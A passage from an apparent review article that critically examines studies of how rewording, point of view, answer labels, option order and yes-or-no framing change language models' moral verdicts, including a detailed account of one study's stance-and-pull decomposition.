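| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

The paper treats the surface flips as little more than noise because their rate, 7.5%, falls within the models' self-disagreement range of 4 to 13%. But that range counts posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas a flip means that a separate run differed from the majority of three, which happens less often. If a model gives one verdict 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will fail to be unanimous in 27% of cases, but a separate run will differ from their majority in only 12%.

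With two plausible verdicts, the second of these rates is always between one third and two thirds of the first. The 7.5% should therefore be compared with a rate between 2.8 and 5.5%, which suggests that small edits probably do change a few verdicts in every hundred. The effect is clearest for GPT-4.1, where 7.3% of verdicts flipped and noise would account for at most 2.6%. DeepSeek's surface flips could all be noise. A more exact correction would need at least two runs of each rewritten post, but the study ran each only once.

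### Changing who tells the story

The point-of-view rewrites flipped 24.3% of verdicts, which exceeds the noise by any estimate. The cause is less clear. One rewrite turned the post into a neutral account of "the main person" and flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other removed Reddit's slang and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?". It still flipped 21.3%, even though it kept the same first-person narrator.

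The instructions to the judging models changed along with the story. For the original posts, the prompt named the subreddit and offered its acronyms as answers, such as NAH for "No Assholes Here". For the first-person rewrite, it mentioned no forum and offered labels such as "No_One_At_Fault". A flip could therefore come from the retelling, the new labels, or the missing signal that this was a Reddit post, which the models had probably seen often in training. Pairing each version of the story with each set of labels would have separated these causes. The six-point gap between the two rewrites is better evidence about the narrator's role, though their labels also differed slightly.

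Even if only the narrator had changed, it is debatable whether the moral question would be the same. One could argue that it would, because the same people did the same things, and changing a pronoun doesn't affect whether they were wrong. But a first-person story is testimony from an interested party. When the narrator says "I tried to nudge her", a sensible listener may wonder whether it was more than a nudge, whereas a neutral account presents the nudge as fact. "Am I at fault?" can also be a request for reassurance or advice, while the same question about a stranger is only a request for an assessment. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that their rewrites may subtly change how prominent someone's intentions are, or how socially distant the people seem.

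When a rewrite changed whether a model blamed the narrator, the verdict moved towards blame 1,852 times and away from it 1,254 times. If models discounted self-serving testimony, a neutral retelling should usually have helped the narrator instead. This result hints that the models had judged narrators somewhat more leniently for telling their own story, but it is only a hint because the counts combine the two rewrites, one of which kept the first person.

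*What Did They Mean?* (2026) found a difference in the same direction. It compared replies to 36 first-person and 36 third-person accounts of comparable ambiguous situations. The replies aligned with the narrator in 36% of the first-person cases and 19% of the third-person cases. With so few cases, the margin of error on that 17-point difference is about 20 points, so chance could explain it.

Another way to test perspective is to keep the story unchanged and assign the model a role. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) told models to imagine being either the narrator of a dilemma or the person opposed to the narrator. On a scale where higher scores mean less blame for the narrator, GPT-4o averaged 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the opponent. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.71, 3.83 and 2.28. These shifts show that perspective alone can change a verdict a lot when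 the facts stay the same. They are not failures on a paraphrase test, because telling a model to imagine being one of the parties all but invites partiality.

### Cues from the narrator and changes in the instructions

The persuasion cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts on average, fewer than the point-of-view rewrites, but some consistently shifted verdicts in one direction. Adding that other people thought the narrator was wrong raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points. Self-justification tended to backfire, raising that share by 1.9 points. When the self-justification edit replaced the tea dilemma's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming the narrator. In its explanation, Claude described the behaviour as "paternalistic".

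The facts about the tea are the same in both versions, but the narrator ends the original wondering whether the question was a mistake and ends the edited version sure that it was not. A human reader might find the second narrator harder to forgive. Cues like these mix new evidence with rhetoric, so a change in judgement after one of them is weaker evidence of instability than a change after an irrelevant sentence about the weather.

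Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions around the story, which they call the protocol. They used 1,200 texts, 100 of them original posts and the rest rewritten. On the original posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions into the system prompt, a separate message that developers use to set up a model, changed 22.5%. The second change flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. The paper describes the moved instructions as identical, but as printed they differ slightly, with shorter definitions of the labels.

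According to the paper, protocol matters more than any other factor, but its comparison uses samples with different mixes of verdicts. The sample for the protocol test contained equal numbers of four verdicts, based on GPT-4.1's first answers, while 55.6% of verdicts in the full set blamed the other party. Those verdicts are by far the most stable, so a sample with fewer of them will show more flips whatever the researchers change. The protocol effects are large, but these figures don't show whether they are larger than the effect of retelling the story.

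A third protocol gave the model the post with no instructions. This changed 55% of verdicts on the original posts. Across the whole sample, the share blaming the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of that change comes from the difficulty of inferring a verdict from free-form advice. The researchers had another model sort the replies into the five categories, and on a test set of 59 it agreed with one human reader 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%. The two humans agreed 67.8% of the time. Agreement was much higher on the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator at all.

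A gentle tone makes such replies harder to classify. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) had a model take Reddit comments that blamed the poster and rewrite them to engage more with the poster's side. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewrites scored considerably higher on common measures of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A classifier that relies on warmth could easily mistake a kind reply that blames the poster for one that clears them.

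Longer reasoning did little to reduce these protocol effects. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under three structured protocols on 69.2% of texts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. Among DeepSeek's models, the rate was 61.3% for the reasoning model R1 and 58.6% for the ordinary V3.

### Which cases flip

Most of the instability was in cases where the blame was shared or absent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that verdicts blaming no one flipped 54.0% of the time and verdicts blaming everyone 50.6%, against 29.8% for the narrator alone and 8.9% for the other party alone. The ranking is more trustworthy than the rates, which conflict with other figures in the paper. Given how common each verdict was, the rates would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, but the paper's overall figure for the eleven edits is 12.4%. Elsewhere in the paper, the rate for verdicts blaming no one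 is 30.2% rather than 54.0%.

The researchers ran 200 of the original posts 15 times on each model to test whether ambiguity predicts flips. They calculated the entropy of the verdicts and divided it by log 5, so that an even split over all five verdicts would score 1. They took entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1 to avoid using the same answer twice. The correlation between entropy and flips ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek (the paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71). Their statistical model predicts that 35 to 55% of verdicts will flip at an entropy of 0.4, compared with 15 to 25% at 0.05.

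Part of this link would exist even if wording had no effect. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two verdicts, so two runs of the identical post would disagree about 46% of the time. The predicted flips on those ambiguous posts are no more than repetition alone would produce. An entropy of 0.05 corresponds to a split of roughly 98 to 2, which gives only about 3% disagreement, and the predicted flips far exceed that. These predictions are rough, since even the lower range lies above the 12.4% average, but they suggest that rewording has its most visible effect on posts where the model had seemed almost certain. Such flips are worse for a user than flips on close calls, because asking the same question five times would not have revealed the problem.

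### Two measurements from 2024

The models in earlier work gave answers that were harder to reduce to a label. In *SaGE*, Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions. They kept paraphrases that scored above 0.8 on ParaScore, which rewards texts that keep the meaning but use different words. Eleven models answered the questions. For each answer, a language model then wrote a "rule of thumb", a short general principle that the answer seemed to follow and that answers with no phrases in common could share. For an answer that blames the narrator of the tea dilemma, this might be "You should respect an adult's choices about what she drinks."

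Software then converted each rule into a list of numbers, arranged so that rules with similar meanings have similar lists. The rules for one question form a graph, a set of points joined by lines, in which each line carries the similarity of two rules. Each rule *i* receives a share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the total similarity:

$$p_i = \frac{\sum_j \text{sim}(i,j)}{\sum_k \sum_j \text{sim}(k,j)}$$

The score is 1 − λ*H* / log *n*, where *H* is the entropy of these shares, λ is the average similarity between rules, and log *n* is the maximum entropy for *n* rules. The subtraction from 1 is there so that a high score should mean high consistency.

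The subtraction cannot be right, because five identical rules have equal shares, which give the maximum entropy, so a perfectly consistent model would score zero. The printed formula also omits the minus sign from entropy, which would push every score above 1. The published scores range from 0.243 to 0.681 and broadly rise with similarity, which fits λ*H*/log *n* with no subtraction.

On that reading, the entropy has little effect on the score. If four rules are identical and the fifth has a similarity of only 0.2 to each of them, *H*/log *n* is 0.95 and λ is 0.68, for a score of 0.65. If all five rules have a similarity of 0.2 to one another, *H*/log *n* is 1, the same as for five identical rules, so only λ distinguishes the two cases. SaGE is therefore close to an average similarity. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the top score, 0.681, when the researchers applied the measure directly to its answers,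 but this does not mean that 32% of its verdicts changed.

The study also compared rewording with plain repetition. As the temperature rose, answers to the same question became less alike, while answers to five paraphrases differed about as much as before. Bonagiri and colleagues concluded that lowering the temperature would not fix inconsistency between wordings. This makes sense, because a lower temperature strengthens whatever preference each wording produces, and two wordings can produce opposite preferences. Providing a human-written rule helped somewhat more, raising GPT-3.5's score from 0.438 to 0.548.

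*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) directly measured models' verdicts on scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must spare one of two groups, such as a boy or an elderly man. To keep models from avoiding the question, the prompt ended with a partial answer that the model had to continue by naming a group. The paraphrase check used five wordings in 14 languages on Llama 3 8B and 70B at temperature zero.

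Fleiss' kappa for the five wordings was 0.56, and two wordings gave the same verdict 81% of the time. At least four of the five agreed in 75.9% of cases, though five coin tosses would agree that closely 37.5% of the time. The larger model was more consistent than the smaller one. Both models are old, and forcing a model to choose whom to kill may produce less settled answers than asking it for advice.

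### What ten pairs can show

A more recent study, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), found that rewording a scenario rarely changed a model's verdict. It compared five models with their reasoning switched off or at its minimum ("instant" mode) and with light reasoning switched on ("thinking" mode). The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. Each answered 100 scenarios three times in each mode. The set included ten pairs of paraphrases, and every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both wordings in nine or ten pairs. Claude and DeepSeek gave matching verdicts on all ten pairs in instant mode and on nine in thinking mode.

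Madur lists the hypothesis that rewording causes flips as "rejected" and calls this the study's most surprising result. Each model was tested on only ten pairs, which is too few to support that conclusion. A score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true consistency anywhere from about 55% to over 99%, and ten out of ten is compatible with 70%. A model that flipped on 24.3% of pairs, the rate van Nuenen and Sachdeva found for changes in point of view, would still score nine or ten about a quarter of the time. Pooling the five models does not give fifty independent tests, because they all saw the same ten pairs, and those pairs may have been easy. A study would need nearly 400 pairs to measure a flip rate of 10% to within 3 points. Madur does give intervals of about 20 points either way and describes the scores as counts rather than precise rates.

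The drop from ten to nine in thinking mode is a single pair, so the same caution applies. The comparison between modes over all 100 scenarios is more informative. Switching on reasoning changed the majority verdict on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek and 9% for Qwen. Repeated samples within one mode varied on 0 to 7 scenarios, so the smaller of these changes could be noise. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen used 2,639, so Claude's stability may only mean that its two modes differed little.

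The study also included ten sets of three scenarios that differed only in a detail such as a person's nationality, religion or age. DeepSeek's verdict varied within three of the ten sets in instant mode and one in thinking mode. For GPT-5.5 and Qwen, the number fell from two to one each. Reasoning may make verdicts more consistent, but again these are differences of one or two sets.

### Spreading a case over a conversation

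People rarely give a chatbot all the relevant considerations in one message. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) describes 48,000 simulated conversations about 200 dilemmas, half everyday problems and half situations an AI agent might face. Each dilemma came with one reason for an action and one against it. The simulated user gave both reasons in one message or in two successive messages, in either order, then asked "So what do I do?" In some conversations the user first stated an opinion. In others the user changed the subject to the weather, or added a new, relevant fact. Another model rated each reply from −1 (definitely do not do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

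The weather did not affect the ratings of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Relevant facts generally did, although Claude's ratings barely changed when a new fact favoured an action in the dilemmas for AI agents. When the user stated an opinion, the Gemini and GPT models' ratings moved towards it by 0.04 to 0.13 points on average, or 2 to 6.5% of the scale. Claude's ratings showed no significant shift. These averages are small, but individual ratings moved by as much as 1.5 points, enough to reverse a clear recommendation.

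Reversing the order of the two reasons changed whether the model recommended the action in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons over two messages instead of one changed the recommendation in 10 to 24%. Some of these recommendations would probably have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. The researchers set the temperature to zero and fixed the seed, but they ran each conversation only once, and long answers can diverge even under those settings.

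Random flips should favour the first reason as often as the second, so the direction of the flips helps separate the order effect from noise. All four models gave significantly more weight to the later reason when the reasons came in separate messages. The average effect of order was not significant when both came in one message, so more of those flips may be noise.

Tennant and colleagues treat order as morally irrelevant, which it surely is in a written list, but in a conversation order may carry some information. A friend who hears the case for confronting a colleague, gives an opinion, and then hears "but she's just lost her father" may reasonably take the remark as an objection to that opinion. The researchers also note that a user might raise later considerations to persuade. Order still doesn't justify a different recommendation once both reasons have been given, but its effect is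 a little less arbitrary than a change caused by adding an irrelevant sentence.

### Why the results differ

The studies' results differ partly because "rewording" covers very different changes. Changing the stated time of day alters a few tokens, whereas a third-person retelling alters nearly every sentence and, in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, the answer labels too. A conversation adds the model's own earlier replies to the prompt. Li and colleagues went even further beyond paraphrase, turning dilemmas into scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, with images, dialogue and memory. Nine of the 12 models behaved significantly differently in these scenes than in a text-only version. Flip rates mostly rise as the changes get larger, and so does the chance that the case itself has changed.

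The measured flip rate also depends on what counts as a flip. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models could choose from five verdicts, and 42% of the flips left the narrator's guilt unchanged, for example by moving from "the narrator is at fault" to "everyone is". Counting only flips that cleared or condemned the narrator would reduce the overall rate from 12.4% to about 7%. Madur's yes-or-no verdicts cannot record these smaller changes. Combining results from several models can also make the same behaviour look much less stable. In Carro and colleagues' study, paraphrasing changed the answer of at least one of four models on more than half of the questions, but an average flip rate of 13% per model could produce that result if the models flipped on different questions.

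The figures also differ because the studies used different scenarios. Madur's set includes classic trolley problems, which philosophers have discussed so often that a model may have learned to give the usual answer however the problem is worded. Tennant and colleagues chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree, and Reddit posts include both kinds.

Newer models may also be steadier. The models Madur tested were more recent than van Nuenen and Sachdeva's and reversed their judgements less often, but they were tested on different scenarios, different rewordings and only ten pairs. A fairly easy test would be to run the surface edits from the Reddit study on current models, with several runs of every version.

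## Changing the answer format: yes or no, option order and labels

Suppose someone sends a model the tea dilemma in two separate conversations, changing only the final question. The first version ends with "Was it acceptable to ask whether she was sure? Answer yes or no." The second ends with "Was it wrong to ask?" A model that clears the narrator should answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. If it answers "no" to both, it has blamed the narrator in the first conversation and cleared the narrator in the second.

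This can happen because the probability of an answer token, such as "no", "B" or "7", depends on the story, on how often the token followed similar instructions in the training text, and on its position among the options. If the story leaves the model close to undecided, the other influences can determine the answer.

### Relabelling the options

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, changed the outcome labels in dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. In one dilemma, the car can drive on and kill three elderly people crossing on a red light, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The prompt called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked which was better. An earlier study by Takemoto had given several models 50,000 such choices and inferred from the answers whom each model preferred to spare.

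Oh and Demberg first reproduced the earlier results for Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, and then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The model now chose (B) almost every time it gave a valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

A model that always picks (B) appeared to have preferences because of a flaw in the earlier scenarios. The first option favoured the larger group in about 75% of the scenarios that varied group size, and pets over people in about 75% of those that varied species. A model that picked the first option regardless of its content would therefore have seemed to favour larger groups and to prefer pets to people.

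Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios and compared 16 prompt forms on four open models. The forms differed in their labels, the order of the two cases, and small details such as the marks separating the instructions from the cases. The table gives the share of choices that differed from those made with the original form, and the share of scenarios on which the model made the same choice in all 16 forms.

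| Model | Labels changed to (A) and (B) | Order of the two cases reversed | Same choice in all 16 forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 51.7% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 78.2% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 43.1% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 19.3% | 12.6% |

A model that guessed at random would change its choice half the time, so Mistral's 78% probably reflects a systematic preference. A preference for one position fits the results better than the preference for one label that Oh and Demberg propose, because only 10% of Mistral's choices changed when they swapped the labels and left the cases where they were. If the model had been following the label "Case 1", that swap should have changed most of its choices.

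Some of the changes must be sampling noise, since the temperature was 0.6, but the study did not measure how often a model changed its answer when the same prompt was repeated. Changing only the separator altered 10.9% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices, and noise probably accounts for no more than that. The new labels altered nearly twice as many. The results in the last column are also slightly better than they look. If each form had changed choices independently at the average rates, fewer than 3% of scenarios would have kept the same choice across all 16 forms, so the largest model seems to have had a core of scenarios on which its choice was fairly stable.

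Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. To check that the models could follow the instructions, they also offered choices with an obvious answer, such as killing three pedestrians or swerving and sparing them. The models were highly accurate on these. But this result also supports a milder conclusion, that a label may bias every answer and change the choice only where the model has no strong preference.

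### Answering no to both questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a similar problem with yes-or-no questions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates it with a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One can ask whether to leave the call and help, or whether to stay on it. The pair of answers shows what kind of bias is at work:

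| | "Do you leave the call?" | "Do you stay on the call?" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to help | Yes | No |
| Prefers not to act | No | Yes |
| Pulled towards "no" | No | No |

The first two patterns are consistent. The third gives opposite advice depending on how the person happened to ask.

Cheung and colleagues found that language models tend to favour inaction and to answer "no". Their first study compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, and the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. The second study, with 474 participants, found that most of the models also tended to answer "no", and the third replicated both results with everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. 404 Media reports that the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the four models.

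The bias probably comes from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a comparison of three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases. The version without chatbot training showed neither, and nor did Centaur, a version trained on data from psychology experiments. Since Centaur also had further training, further training alone does not explain the biases, though results from one family of models may not hold for others.

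### Order, refusals and a change of question

The order of "yes" and "no" can matter too. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tested four OpenAI models on two dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push someone in front of the trolley. Each model answered 100 times with the options given as "Yes or No", as in the original prompt, and 100 times with "No or Yes".

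GPT-4o-mini approved of pulling the lever in 100% of runs when "Yes" was listed first and 88% when "No" was first. Reversing the order mainly affected whether o3-mini, a reasoning model, answered at all. On the footbridge dilemma, its refusals fell from 86% to 52%, its "no" answers rose from 12% to 46%, and its "yes" answers stayed at 2%. Discarding refusals would make approval appear to fall from 14% to 4%, even though the number of approvals did not change.

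Another variant replaced "Should I" with "Is it morally permissible to". GPT-4o-mini's approval of pushing the person rose from 7% to 92%. The model did not necessarily contradict itself, because an act can be permissible without being what one should do, though Himmelreich treats the two wordings as equivalent. On the trolley problem, GPT-4o answered "yes" 14% of the time to "Should I" and 99% of the time to the question about permissibility, mainly because 69% of its replies to "Should I" were refusals or gave no clear answer. The 14% therefore mostly reflected a tendency to avoid giving advice, rather than a moral objection to pulling the lever.

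GPT-4o-mini also answered "Yes" to a trolley prompt in which Himmelreich had reversed the meanings of "Yes" and "No". This suggests that the model favours the word itself, but an ordinary question can't isolate that tendency. A model that answers "yes" to a prompt containing "Answer yes or no" has also affirmed the question and chosen the option printed first. Asking the opposite question shows whether the model is biased overall, but not whether the bias comes from affirming the question, the word "yes" or the order of the options.

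### A rating to compare the answers with

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports an experiment designed to separate the three. It used 20 established dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted dying and the redistribution of money. In each, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Only the question after the story changed. Ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning the model could do, for a total of 1.35 million runs at a temperature of 1. Two dilemmas about a vet triggered refusals from some models, so the main comparisons use the other 18.

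Huang first needed an estimate of each model's stance that did not rely on choosing between two answers. The models rated how acceptable each course was, in separate runs. There were 24 forms of the rating question, which varied the scale (0 to 10 or 0 to 100), which end of the scale meant "acceptable", the wording, and which of the two courses the model rated. After converting all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, Huang subtracted one average from the other:

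$$\theta = \bar{a}_{\text{greater good}} - \bar{a}_{\text{rule}}$$

If breaking the rule averages 0.7 and keeping it averages 0.4, the stance θ is +0.3. If the model rates the two as equally acceptable, θ is zero, which is called a tie in the section below.

The ratings also changed with the format. Estimates from different forms typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, and in the median configuration about 90% of that variation came from the form rather than chance. This variation was still small compared with the bias in the yes-or-no answers, which reached 0.9. The ratings could also reveal a real difference between models. Gemini 3 Flash gave a θ of +0.99 on a dilemma about Rwanda for which all 22 other configurations gave negative scores, and its free-text answers were consistent with that score.

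### Splitting a pair of answers into stance and pull

To measure the effect of the format, Huang compares two forms that ask for the same decision but differ in one feature of the answer. For the tea dilemma, let *p*<sub>+</sub> be the probability that the model clears the narrator when this requires the answer "yes" ("Was it acceptable?"), and let *p*<sub>−</sub> be the probability when it requires the answer "no" ("Was it wrong?"). Then

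$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here *z* estimates the stance and *b* the pull of the format. Both run from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model clears the narrator 30% of the time on the first question and 80% on the second. Then *z* = 0.3 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.1 and *b* = 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5. The model clears the narrator 55% of the time on average, so its stance is only very slightly in the narrator's favour. The pull is much larger, and its negative sign means that it is towards "no", which the model answered 70% of the time on the first question and 80% on the second. A model that cleared the narrator 55% of the time on both questions would have the same stance, 0.1, but no pull.

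In the correction for paraphrase tests, the effect of wording was (*p* − *q*)². This is the square of *b*, so *b* adds only the direction of the effect. Over equal numbers of the two questions, the share of "yes" answers is (1 + *b*)/2, or 25% in this example. A consistent model would answer "yes" half the time whatever its stance, because each "yes" to one question goes with a "no" to the other.

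An evaluator who asks both questions can average the results to remove the pull and keep *z*. Someone seeking advice normally asks only one of them, so they get either the 30% or the 80%.

### Separating the word, its place and its meaning

The next step is to vary two features at once. Huang asked "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", each with the answers listed as "yes or no" and as "no or yes". This gives one pull, *d*<sub>yf</sub>, for the forms with "yes" first and another, *d*<sub>nf</sub>, for those with "no" first. A pull towards the word "yes" or "no" will be the same in both orders, whereas a pull towards the first or last option will change sign. Therefore

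$$b_{\text{word}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} + d_{\text{nf}}), \qquad b_{\text{position}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(d_{\text{yf}} - d_{\text{nf}})$$

and the two add up to *d*<sub>yf</sub>, the figure that an ordinary test with "yes" first would report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off had the largest such figure, −0.91. This is the sum of its word term, −0.70, which is a bias toward "no", and its position term, −0.21, which is a bias toward the last option. With "yes or no", both biases favor "no", and the model answered "yes" less than 5% of the time over the two opposite questions. With "no or yes", the position bias favors "yes", so the sum is −0.70 + 0.21 = −0.49, or about 25% "yes".

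The word term still combines a preference for the word "yes" with a tendency to affirm the question. To separate them, Huang had the models answer with letters, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Eight forms covered every combination of approve or oppose, which letter meant "yes", and which answer came first. Each letter and each position stood for "yes" equally often, so averaging cancels any preference for a letter or position. This leaves the tendency to pick whichever answer affirms the question, even when doing so gives contradictory verdicts on "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" Huang calls this tendency verdict attachment.

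| Model, with reasoning off | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Attachment to the affirmative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary test for bias toward "yes", since it answered "yes" about 46% of the time over the two opposite questions. But when it answered with letters, it chose the affirmative 71% of the time. This tendency to choose the affirmative appeared with all five sets of labels that Huang crossed in this way, at each of three reasoning levels, with values from +0.16 to +0.42. Claude Sonnet 5 showed it too, at +0.26 with reasoning off, although its apparent bias was only +0.07.

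It is unclear how Luna's two results fit together, because an ordinary "yes" also affirms the question. If the pulls add together, a pull of about −0.45 towards the word "no" must have cancelled the attachment in the yes-or-no forms. Alternatively, the attachment may arise only when a model has to translate its answer into a letter. In that case, there was no attachment in ordinary questions for the ordinary test to detect, and the +0.42 is a reason for caution about letter formats.

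Labelling the options with letters nearly eliminated Sonnet 4.5's bias towards the affirmative answer but introduced a bias towards the letter B (−0.40). These figures are based on only 11 dilemmas, because many of the model's replies did not contain a valid letter.

Neutrality could explain Sonnet's answers, since a person who neither approves nor opposes can honestly answer "no" to both questions. Huang gives three reasons to doubt this explanation. First, models asked for a decision in their own words almost always made one. Second, the pull towards "no" fell sharply when arbitrary labels replaced the words. Third, GPT-5.4-mini was near a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, about as many as Sonnet, yet its word term was only −0.03. The first reason is the weakest, because a model that was neutral could still choose when pressed.

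Every configuration had at least one pull whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, and 20 of the 23 still did after correcting for the number of comparisons and leaving out pulls below 0.05. Repeating a question thousands of times measures a model's answers to these dilemmas very precisely, but each comparison covers at most 18 dilemmas and provides much weaker evidence about other dilemmas. Huang's simulation also suggests that the intervals would contain the true value about 90% of the time rather than 95%. The dilemmas are well known, so the models may have learned the usual answers, as they may have with Madur's trolley problems.

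### Another way to reverse the question

In a supplement to the main experiment, Huang asked about opposite courses of action, in the style of Cheung and colleagues, instead of switching between "approve" and "oppose". For the roommate, the two questions would be "Do you leave the call?" and "Do you stay on the call?"

Luna's bias towards the affirmative fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with the labels A and B, and the new confidence interval included zero. It fell by a similar amount with two other sets of labels. Luna's yes-or-no answers also developed a bias towards the word "no", with the word term going from −0.03 to −0.29. Luna's contradictions had depended on a particular pair of verbs, and the new questions produced a different kind of contradiction.

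The apparent bias of both Claude models grew, from −0.91 to −0.96 for Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.74 to −0.94 for Haiku 4.5. This also weakens the defence from neutrality, because a person who must either leave the call or stay on it cannot sensibly answer "no" to both.

So the +0.42 correctly measures how Luna answers one family of questions, but it doesn't describe Luna well in general. Huang accepts this limit. The supplement covered three configurations, and the attachment in Claude Sonnet 5 and the other models has not been tested in the same way.

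### Why the pull is largest near a tie

A format can only change an answer that the model might have given differently. Huang describes this with a formula that links the ratings to the forced choices:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The stance θ comes from the ratings, and *m* is how far the format shifts that stance. The parameter *s* is how gradually the choice moves from one course to the other as the stance changes, so a small *s* means the model is decisive.

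Suppose the format shift *m* is −0.3 and *s* is 0.3. If the model rates the two courses equally, θ is 0, the probabilities are σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73, and the pull *b* is −0.46. If θ is 0.9, the probabilities are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(4) = 0.98, and the pull is only −0.10. The shift is the same in both cases, but it has less effect in the second because the probabilities are already close to 1.

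For a more decisive model, with *s* = 0.1, the tied case gives 0.05 and 0.95, so the model answers each form very consistently but gives opposite verdicts on the two. Repeating either question alone would suggest a firm opinion. This may partly explain why, in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, retelling a Reddit post could change verdicts that had hardly varied when the researchers repeated the original.

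The formula also shows why a small average bias can mean different things. GPT-5.4-mini had little word bias even though nearly all the dilemmas were close calls for it, which is fairly good evidence that the words do not affect it much. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small average bias, but only three dilemmas were close calls for it, and according to the fitted formula, its strong opinions hid two sizeable pulls. The models' good results on Oh and Demberg's obvious choices could hide a pull in the same way.

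Huang checked the formula by predicting Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new dilemmas. The predicted word and position terms were −0.44 and −0.37, and the observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and the average from the old dilemmas would have predicted the position effect better. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding the averages than for predicting which answers will flip.

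### What reasoning repaired

Switching on reasoning did not always make the models reason much, as was also the case with Claude in Madur's study. At the low setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99.1% of runs and Luna used none in 60.5%. In one configuration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was allowed 8,000 tokens and used a median of seven.

Where models did reason at length, the largest biases shrank. The apparent bias moved towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Claude Opus 5. But reasoning did not reduce every bias. At maximum reasoning, Sonnet 4.6's pull towards the last option fell from 0.13 to 0.02, but its word pull persisted. Huang collected those answers about two weeks after the others, so the date may have contributed. GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at the low setting and +0.11 at the high one.

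Luna's apparent bias hardly changed as reasoning increased, at −0.08, −0.07 and −0.09, so an ordinary test would have found no effect. Over the same settings, its tendency to favour the affirmative answer fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Himmelreich's reasoning models approved of pulling the lever in 86 to 100% of runs whatever the prompt, but o3-mini's approval in the footbridge case ranged from 2% to 71%.

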